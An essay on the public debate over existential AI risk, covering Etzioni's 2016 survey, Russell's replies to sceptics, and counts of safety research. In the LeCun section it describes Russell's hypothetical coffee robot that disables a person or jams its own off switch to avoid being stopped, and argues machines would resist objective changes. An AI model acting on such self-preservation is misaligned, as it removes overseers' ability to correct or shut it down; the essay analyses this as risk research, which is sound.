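By spring 2015 the argument had turned to what AI researchers believed. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted several who were unconcerned, including Etzioni, who said the popular fear equates intelligence with autonomy and wrongly assumes that a smart computer will create its own goals. Russell's argument does not assume this, because in it the harm comes from a goal that people supply. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of eminent researchers who were worried. Neither list was a representative sample, so both could be accurate, and readers could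 not tell which view was more common.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people it honours for sustained contributions to AI. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

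Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". About six weeks later the magazine published a reply by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the same results would have supported an opposite headline, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The table shows how one set of answers produces both figures.

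| When superintelligence will arrive | Fellows | Share | Counted as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" | Counted as "inevitable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | No | Yes |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | No | Yes |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Never | 20 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Total | 80 | 100% | 92.5% | 75% |

The 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" make up most of both totals. That answer would fit someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 as well as someone who expected it in 2500. Russell chose it himself, and Etzioni's reading counted him as an expert who saw no threat. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because the fellows gave their expectations and had no way to show how sure they were. Dafoe and Russell offered that headline to make a point about Etzioni's.

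Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers had asked about danger directly, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But the questionnaire carried its organisers' names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, which may have made people who took the subject seriously more likely to answer. Dafoe was not disinterested either, since a notice from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute describes him as a research associate there.

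Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni had complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, and they replied that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not forgetting about cheap electricity.

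They were right that the poll could not support the headline. But Etzioni's underlying idea is more reasonable than his use of the figures. If a technology is many decades away, researchers may know too little about its design to do useful safety work on it now. A survey to test that idea would have to cover when the machines will come, how long the safety work will take, and how much of it can start early. Neither Etzioni nor Bostrom had figures on the safety work.

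Etzioni responded within the same article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He agreed that scientists should judge claims about the risk from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". This was better deliberation than the competing lists, because each side addressed what the other had written and Etzioni took back the insult. But he did not address the point that he had never asked his survey respondents about a threat.

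### Money and coverage by 2018

Safety research grew quickly after the letter. Farquhar's post puts spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety. University spending on technical safety work went from nothing in 2015 to about $1.2 million in 2016, after the institute's grants began.

Capabilities research was growing from a far larger base. AI Impacts provisionally estimates that equity deals with AI start-ups totaled about $5 billion in 2016 and were growing by around 50% a year. On these numbers, start-ups raised about $1,000 for every dollar of safety spending in 2015 and about $760 in 2016. The ratio fell, but the difference between the two sums grew by well over a billion dollars, so in 2017 the same figures could have been cited to show that the imbalance was shrinking or growing. The comparison is rough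 because start-ups spend investors' money on sales as well as research, and the figure leaves out work inside companies such as Google and Facebook.

The new funding was also fragile. Projected safety spending for 2017 was about $9 million, and the first academic grants were due to end in 2018, though the Future of Life Institute had announced a second round. Meanwhile, the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million centre, three times the projected safety spending, without specifying its plans.

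The most visible press coverage still focused on famous people. When Zuckerberg made his remark about safer cars in July 2017, Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

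## Russell's account of why the debate was poor, 2019 to 2020

Russell tried to explain why people argued so badly about advanced AI, using the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg as an example. His explanation takes up a chapter of *Human Compatible*, which he adapted for IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that he had mostly found "various forms of denial".

The replies Russell collected fall into five groups. Some people told him that superintelligence is impossible, or that the word means nothing. Some said it was too far off to worry about. Others proposed an easy remedy, such as switching the machine off or leaving out the dangerous drives. Some called worried people Luddites, who fear technology because they don't understand it, and others said that anyone who mentions the risks of AI is denying its benefits.

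Russell put the weakest replies under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, and so never will. He attributed the remarks to well-known AI researchers without naming them, which spared them embarrassment but also prevents readers from checking whether they meant something better. The remark about calculators could be a clumsy way of saying that being very good at one task doesn't give a machine power outside it, which is true and worth discussing.

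The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) that the chapter was the highlight of the book as a public statement by a leading scientist, and that Russell treated the counterarguments with "the contempt they deserve". Russell was slightly more cautious, writing that reasonable objections might exist but that he had yet to see one. The fair way to test his claim is against the arguments attributed to named people.

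### Kevin Kelly on the many dimensions of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

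Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. The reply succeeds because one species can have another at its mercy even if no single scale of intelligence exists.

But Russell was answering one sentence of a long essay, and Kelly made better arguments elsewhere in it. Kelly argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He pointed out that 200 years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He used "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that even a brilliant mind that had read all of biology could not work out how cells age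 without experiments.

The argument from trade-offs fails for much the same reason as the one about ladders. Machines changed work and war without any one of them matching a person at everything, and AI systems that excelled only at planning and persuasion could do a lot of harm. The point about experiments is stronger because it gives a good reason to doubt that a new superintelligence could master the physical world within days, though Russell's argument does not depend on that. Other readers have disagreed about the essay as a whole. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found it unconvincing, while The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* called Kelly's points "pretty sensible objections".

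Russell gave a fuller answer in June 2020, when Pinker raised a similar doubt in a podcast conversation, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits* (2020). Machines already play the board game Go far better than people. Go is easy in that the players see the whole board, know all the rules and choose among a couple of hundred moves. In the real world much is hidden, people have to learn many of the rules, and a human body has about 600 muscles that can each move perhaps ten times a second. AI researchers try to remove Go's restrictions without making the decisions worse. If they removed them all, they would have a machine that was better than people at making decisions in general, and they would not have needed a scale of intelligence to build it. Russell called this conceivable but did not insist that it was plausible.

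### Andrew Ng on the distant future

Russell answered Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars with an analogy to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. Suppose that safe designs take 30 years to develop. If superintelligent machines are 50 years away, the work can wait 20 years, but if they are 25 years away, it is already five years late. When nobody knows either number, the belief that such machines are far off is by itself a poor reason to wait.

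This answers the remark as Ng made it. A better version of his argument is that researchers may know too little about the machines to do useful work yet, which is the idea behind Etzioni's reading of his own poll. LeCun made the same point in 2019, saying that until someone has the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The asteroid comparison doesn't answer this version, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what it would take to deflect it.

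Russell replied to LeCun that people already knew one important thing about the design, which is that almost all AI systems optimise a fixed objective. One can ask what happens as they get better at this without knowing how they will improve. That is a good reason to study objectives early, but it doesn't apply to every safety problem, since some may depend on details that nobody can foresee.

Progress since then has weakened the "too far off" objection, but it has also made Russell's own forecasts look poor. In the 2020 conversation he said that most experts expected superintelligent AI around the middle of the century, but that he was more conservative and would be reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century. When people said that deep learning systems a thousand times larger would be more intelligent than humans, he said, "I just smile." He and Pinker agreed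 that deep learning was reaching its limits. Pinker complained that a request for music players without a camera produced a list of players with discussions of their cameras. Russell expected machines to understand language in a simplified sense during the 2020s, but he thought this would come from combining deep learning with older symbolic and probabilistic methods.

Much larger deep learning systems now handle Pinker's question easily. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows AI systems above the human baseline on several benchmarks. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer, the best accuracy rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, against 72.35% for people. Such results show that an expert worried about AI could still underestimate the method driving it, though they do not give a date for superintelligence.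 Russell's case for starting early holds up because it relied on uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive, not on his own guess.

Some recent evidence points the other way. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) finds that scaling is reaching its limits. If that is right, further progress may need new ideas, whose timing is harder to predict. But a summary of the same report in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes "a technology that has outrun both expectations and governance", which gives little reason to delay thinking about it.

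### Luddites and benefits

Etzioni attributed the worry to ignorance. He wrote that people had always feared new technology, from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to those who now feared killer robots. When people don't know how a technology will affect them, he wrote, "our fearful minds fill in the details".

Russell called this a classic ad hominem argument, one that attacks the speaker instead of the claim. He added that Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had all raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified. Their expertise refutes the charge of ignorance, but it doesn't show that their concerns are justified.

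Etzioni and Zuckerberg also suggested that people who dwell on the risks forget or oppose the benefits. Russell repeated the comparison with nuclear engineers and argued that if AI had no benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no risk to discuss. He added that if people do not deal with the risks, they will lose the benefits. He cited the nuclear industry, which added about a tenth as much net new capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl accident.

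Pinker draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He told Russell that Three Mile Island killed nobody, and that exaggerated fear of nuclear power has left countries burning fossil fuels, which kill far more people. Both accounts fit the fall in construction, since accidents frightened people and they stopped building. The figures therefore cannot show whether a new technology suffers more from too few warnings or too many. Russell also overstated his case when he wrote that unless people mitigate the risks "there will be no benefits", even though he told Pinker about his house in France, where most electricity is nuclear, cheap and reliable.

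Russell's defence of people who raise risks still holds, because someone can want both safer cars and safer AI. But anyone arguing for caution also has to count the deaths that delay would allow. Pinker noted that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people each year, and that affordable self-driving cars could prevent many of those deaths.

### Yann LeCun and the coffee robot

LeCun often said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". This is a good argument against the fear of robots like those in films, because evolution made people compete for mates and resources, and nobody has to design a machine that way.

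Russell agreed that machines need no such instincts, but he argued that a machine will protect itself as a means to almost any other end, an idea known as instrumental convergence. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell made this argument in the comments, and Zador, Bengio and others joined in. A reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

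Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to outcomes with known probabilities, and some outcomes earn a reward. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person intervenes with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan whenever *p* is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred or desire for power.

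LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. In the toy model, a safeguard term is a penalty *c* for pressing the button, which reduces the reward to 1 − *c*. The robot then leaves the person alone if *c* is greater than *p*. The table uses illustrative numbers, with a 1% chance that the person intervenes and a penalty of 0.05, and adds an option that the designers forgot.

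| What the robot does | Chance that it delivers the coffee | Expected score without a safeguard | Expected score with a penalty for harming the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the person | 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Jams its own off switch | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LeCun was right that a simple term removes the harm in Russell's example, but the term covers only what the designers thought of, as Russell said. The last row is close to a suggestion by Zador, who argued that killing people would be a poor plan because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could simply put a forcefield around its off switch. Zador meant this to be reassuring, but Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

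LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could add new terms to its objective when they noticed bad behaviour. He said that even a very intelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person. He added that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

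Adding terms to the objective later is the most important of these, since engineers correct most technologies that way. But a machine that scores its options by its present objective has the same reason to stop people from changing that objective as to stop them from switching it off. Adding terms also works only if people notice the problem while they can still act, as Wiener had warned in 1960. The guardian machine has the same difficulty as the machine it guards against, because somebody has to give it the right objective too.

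The two men also argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this illustrated his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had appeared and the company had corrected them. The case supports both of them. Competent people did choose a bad objective, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do, but they could change it because the system had no way to resist.

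Bengio tried to locate the disagreement by suggesting that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% probability that people could fix a mismatch between machines' objectives and human values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. The figure was only an illustration, but the suggestion was useful because it turned a quarrel about stupidity into a question of how much risk to tolerate. LeCun then listed what he thought everyone accepted: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, people must change them when harm appears, and there should be an easy way to train machines in the details. He wrote that the remaining dispute was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could modify.

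Zador shifted his position slightly, or at least clarified it, by agreeing that matching machines' objectives to human values was an important and unsolved problem. LeCun and Russell did not change their positions. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment on the Alignment Forum, concludes that nobody significantly changed their mind and that "confusion hangs thick in the air". *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes a later public debate in which LeCun still held that people would not build unsafe AI.

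The first of those verdicts seems right, but the second is a bit harsh. By the end, a careful reader could see that the dispute was about whether people could correct a powerful machine in time. LeCun also gave a testable reason for his confidence. He said that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. The computer-using agents in the AI Index are still trained in advance, but they pursue goals over many steps, so his reassurance applies less widely than it did.

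### Rodney Brooks on machines that understand harm

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different objection. He thought a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had given it without understanding that it was causing them problems. A machine that could outmanoeuvre everyone would have to understand people extremely well, so it would surely know that someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't want it to give people tumours for its experiments.

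Russell answered that the machine might know this and not care. The philosopher David Hume argued in the 18th century that reason cannot choose a person's ultimate goals, and Bostrom applied the idea to machines. Russell gave the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. If a machine's objective omits something people value, understanding the omission gives the machine no reason to correct it.

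This defeats the claim that such a machine is impossible, but not a more practical version of Brooks's idea, that engineers could use a machine's understanding of people to interpret their instructions. Russell has little reason to object to that, since the machine he proposes uses what people do and say as evidence of what they want. The two men agree more than their exchange suggests, but Brooks expects a machine that understands people to behave well as a result, whereas Russell thinks that someone has to design it to do so.

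The reply that people can just switch a dangerous machine off involves a similar confusion. Russell compared it to saying that you can beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by putting stones on the right squares, which is true but doesn't help against a better player. In his review, Alexander summarised this as the point that a truly malicious AI would hide its malice. Russell's argument involves no malice, so even Alexander, who admired the chapter, slipped back into the version Russell was trying to replace. Alexander did improve on Russell's answer to the suggestion that people keep the machine in a box. He wrote that if everyone is using thousands of AI systems for everything from driving to choosing the news, boxing them all is no more plausible than keeping electricity in a box.

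### The conversation with Steven Pinker

Pinker had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with any serious risks from AI. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people who point out possible failures, so it makes no sense to cite that culture as a reason not to point them out. He also mentioned Chernobyl and Fukushima. His reply works well against Pinker's written argument, but Pinker offered a better argument in their 2020 conversation.

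He said that even unintelligent machines have more than one goal. A car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter because nobody wants to travel as fast as possible regardless of everything else. An AI system that flooded a town because its instructions mentioned only the water level behind a dam would be stupid, and nobody would put it in charge of a dam without testing it. He quoted Russell's own remark that engineers just call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down.

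Russell thought the number of goals did not matter. However many goals a machine has, they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong if it leaves something out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things they value, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but many people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Adding goals reduces the risk of leaving something out but does not show that the list is complete.

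Russell used Intel's Pentium chip to illustrate the difficulty of testing. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed an error in the circuitry. Testing a very capable AI system properly would require simulating the world and everything the system might do in it. Russell had the stronger argument here, though Pinker could reply that engineers release most products without complete tests and fix them later. That reply would return them to the question of whether people could still correct the system.

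Pinker's argument about priorities was stronger. Some people argue that because extinction would be so bad, even a tiny probability of it justifies a great deal of work. Pinker objected that this reasoning applies to anything that is not logically impossible, including "toxic killer gerbils". He feared that clever people would neglect climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Russell answered that if governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was wise. This is a good reply to the gerbil comparison, because the spending makes AI a real project and not merely a possibility. But neither man tried to estimate how many people should work on AI safety instead of on pandemics.

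Pinker and Russell both shifted their positions slightly. Pinker said that perhaps he had overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, who might need a warning against building a machine that ruthlessly optimises one thing. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either find a way to make the machines safe or put strong restrictions on further development. His article might give a different impression, since it says that success with present methods "could well be catastrophic for the human race". The two statements are consistent if the article describes what would happen without a change of course and his forecast assumes a change. At the end, Russell said that they both forecast sunny weather but differed on how to make sure of it.

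In that conversation, Russell also retold the argument about Facebook. He said he had asked LeCun why Facebook had stopped using clicks, and that LeCun had replied that it was the incorrect objective. In the Facebook thread, Russell asked the question and answered it himself. LeCun had mentioned bad side effects, so the retelling was close in substance, but it attributed Russell's inference to LeCun, and listeners who had not read the thread would have thought LeCun had conceded more than he did.

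### Tribalism and the AI100 sentence

Russell suspected that tribalism lay behind many of these replies, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against apparent attacks on AI. He based this on AI100's first report, which had greatly surprised him by declaring, without giving any argument, that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". He compared this claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

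In context, "a race of superhuman robots" may mean the robots of the cinema and not every machine that could outthink people. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) opens by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional, and the sentence about robots, two sentences later, begins "Unlike in the movies". The overview covers eight areas of life in a typical North American city over the following 15 years, including transport, health care and entertainment. The report also has seventeen authors, and a committee can easily approve a loose phrase in an introduction.

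Some of the authors may also have used "possible" to mean "achievable by us". Brooks, one of the 17, wrote in an essay on the future of AI and robotics that human-level AI is "of course" possible in principle, and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise, but that people might not be clever enough to build it. Others may sincerely have been more doubtful. In Etzioni's poll that same year, a quarter of the fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive, and because the poll was anonymous, they had no public image to protect.

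Some evidence supports Russell's explanation. The overview moves directly from dismissing the robots to praising safer driving and better education, and it treats public trust as something the field has to win. Horvitz's December 2016 slides on the study, AI100's *100 year study on AI presentation* (2016), include one on concerns about the "Rise of the Machines", so the authors evidently knew that they were answering public fears. But people can correct a film for good reasons as well as tribal ones, and a single sentence doesn't show which reason applied. Russell was entitled to complain that the authors had made a large claim without any evidence, though he had little evidence about why they made it.

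The exchanges themselves are better evidence of hostility. LeCun complained on Facebook that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, where Russell had said that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun used words like "moronic" for the designs Russell was worried about. Even so, people do not divide neatly into tribes, since LeCun and Etzioni had both signed the 2015 open letter in favour of safety research.

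An explanation of this kind can also make a debate worse. If Russell says that researchers dismiss the risk out of loyalty to their field, they cannot respond with evidence about machines. They can only defend their characters or question his, perhaps by pointing out that he had a book to sell. Etzioni's remark about fearful minds had the same defect, and Russell rightly objected to it. Yet Russell was trying to explain why the debate was poor, which is hard to do without discussing why people say what they say. It is sensible to answer the argument first and ask about motives only if the answer leaves something unexplained. Russell mostly did this with Kelly, Ng and Brooks. With AI100 there was no argument to answer, but he could have asked its authors what they meant.

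The conversation with LeCun began with an old insult, and several new ones followed. In the conversation with Pinker, Russell accused him of knocking down straw men but did not speculate about his motives, and both men conceded something. Russell and Pinker also had a moderator and nearly two hours, so the difference between the two conversations may have had little to do with motives.

### Restarting the debate

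Russell wanted AI researchers to stop the name-calling and "own the risks and work to mitigate them". He thought the risks were "neither minimal nor insuperable", and that the first step was to replace the standard model with one in which machines are uncertain about what people want. This would shift the debate from whether to worry to how to design the machines, which engineers are better at discussing. Sceptics might fairly answer that his proposal assumes present methods are leading towards disaster, which they dispute.

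Russell's approach at least gave critics something specific to examine. Alexander pointed out a difficulty that Russell also discusses. Suppose a robot learns from good evidence that its owner values a paper clip at 80 cents, when she values it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that her preferences might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will teach it that they do. If it considers every possible pattern, it will learn only what she wanted at one minute of one day in one room. Russell acknowledged that nobody had a working system that solved this. He also told Pinker that a machine which aims to satisfy people's preferences might find it easier to change them. Bengio, who had not fully taken either side in the discussion on Facebook, said there that he liked the approach and that much more research was needed.

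Some people told Russell that nobody can control research. He replied that biologists already have agreements on the use of gene editing. The latest AI100 authors seem to agree with him. According to Stanford HAI's notice for *HAI Seminar The AI 100*, they argue that people should see the deployment of AI as a collective choice.

Russell closed his chapter with a passage that Alexander had written in 2015. According to Alexander, sceptics and believers both said that a couple of bright people should probably start on the preliminary aspects of the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. In his telling, the two sides differed only in which point they put first.

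The joke is fair to several of the people who argued on Facebook. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi, who was more optimistic than Russell, called matching machines to human values a research challenge, and Zador agreed that it was unsolved. The joke fits Pinker badly, because in 2020 he still thought the centres studying existential risk from AI were a misuse of the world's "worry budget". It also describes agreement on very little, since Musk's money was already paying for 37 teams by the end of 2015, which was more work than the two camps had agreed on.

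## How research effort was divided, and what was rewarded, 2017 to 2026

To measure how a whole field divides its effort, someone has to decide which papers are about safety and count them, because a list of grants cannot show this. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, did this for articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles on AI safety, or 2% of all AI research.

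The 2% is an average over six years. Safety articles grew by 315% in that time, to about four times the starting number, while the whole field "more than doubled", according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share was probably rising. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of the field. Five of those six years were also in the earlier average, so even a large change in 2023 would have moved it only a little.

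The share of AI research on safety also varied by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers published between 2017 and 2021, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it misses some Chinese work. But according to ETO's *AI safety* page, the number of Chinese safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones.

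### Counting papers at the leading conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 in 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

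| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper | Other papers minus safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 | 2,683 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 | 4,612 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 | 6,417 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 | 8,165 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 | 10,761 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 | 9,981 |

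As with the funding of 2015 and 2016, the imbalance shrank as a ratio but grew in absolute terms. There were about 299 other papers for each safety paper in 2019, and 11 in 2026. The gap between the number of other papers and the number of safety papers rose from 2,683 to 9,981, and would be larger if the 2026 figures included NeurIPS.

The ratio is the better guide to how researchers choose their subjects, because it accounts for the growth of the conferences. The difference matters more if each new method brings new dangers that somebody has to examine. But safety researchers probably don't have to match capabilities researchers paper for paper, because a good way of detecting deception in language models, for example, might work on many models.

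A language model produced these counts by reading each title and abstract and putting the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people did not intend. The 10,980 "other" papers of 2026 therefore include studies of biased hiring software and of chatbots that make things up, so the ratio of capabilities research to safety research must be lower than 11 to 1.

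The count also leaves out a lot of safety work, since it excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports, blog posts and papers the conferences rejected. It gives every paper the same weight, whether two students wrote it or a company spent millions of dollars on the experiments.

A second count suggests that the trend is real. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The three-conference count gave 0.7% and 6.1% for the same years. Both counts used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and similar definitions of safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Silva also had another developer's model repeat the first sorting on a sample, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research in 98% of cases, after weighting. Silva also found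 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, the first year in which safety papers outnumbered them. Together, safety and ethics papers made up 12.4% of those accepted that year, nearly double the share for safety alone.

Much of what counts as safety research is only loosely related to Russell's question. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and 457 are on alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their makers intend. Only 101 (4.3%) are on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Silva put 28 papers (1.3%) under the same four headings. Both shares are small, but the gap between them shows how much the count depends on where a classifier puts borderline papers.

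Those four subjects account for well under 1% of conference papers, but counting only them as work on "what happens if we succeed" would leave out other relevant research. Work on reading a model's internal states may help to expose a dangerous plan, even if the abstract mentions only a small model and a simple task. Alignment training is harder to judge because it can make a model safer but also makes it more useful to customers, so some papers on it would probably exist even if nobody were worried about safety.

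The growth came mostly from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in AI safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available did, or 16%. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion. Russell recalled that most people worried about superhuman AI in 2010 were outside mainstream AI research, and these figures suggest that the mainstream has since taken up at least some of their subjects.

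### Why the two counts do not make one trend

The two main counts of safety research, 2% of AI papers in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026, can't be combined to show growth because they measure different things. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which includes robustness, explanation and unwanted bias. Under ETO's definition, a paper that explains why a program flagged a patch on a lung scan as a tumour can count as safety research, but it would fall under reliability in the conference count.

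ETO also searches a much larger body of literature, of which papers from the three conferences are a small part. In 2022 the conference count found a share of 1.0%, about half of ETO's average for the six years ending then, although one would expect more research on the risks of the most advanced models at conferences that attract the people who build them. Comparing ETO's average with the conference figure for 2026 would therefore show a fourfold increase, while the conference figures alone show an eightfold increase from 2022.

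ETO's method can also misclassify articles. Its staff labelled a sample by hand, wrote rules that picked out safety articles with at least 74% precision, and used those rules to train the program that sorted the rest. ETO calls the results estimates. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of 1–3% is close to ETO's figure, and comparing it with the conference count requires the same caution.

Counts of people are even rougher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. These estimates rely partly on guesses about what fraction of staff worked on AI safety at organisations that also did other work. Readers also objected that the list of groups doing non-technical work included Google DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

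### What companies publish and what they keep to themselves

The companies that build the most advanced models also employ many of the people who study their risks. Google DeepMind authors appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. It is difficult to say what share of the companies' research these papers represent.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and used a language model to judge from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Anthropic has a reputation as the company most concerned with safety, which Finke concluded it had earned mostly around 2023.

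Readers quickly found problems with that conclusion. One pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Another noted that the three companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which counts as non-safety work. Finke accepted the first criticism and promised a new version. He had already warned that a blog post and a research paper are not equal units, and that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

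The second criticism is more serious, because a better search of public documents can't answer it. Suppose a company runs 80 capabilities projects and 20 safety projects, and publishes 10 of the capabilities projects and 15 of the safety projects. Safety makes up 60% of its published projects but 20% of all its projects. Withholding more safety work would lower the published share. Companies have reasons to keep both kinds of work private, since capabilities results help competitors and some safety results would embarrass the company or help people misuse its models.

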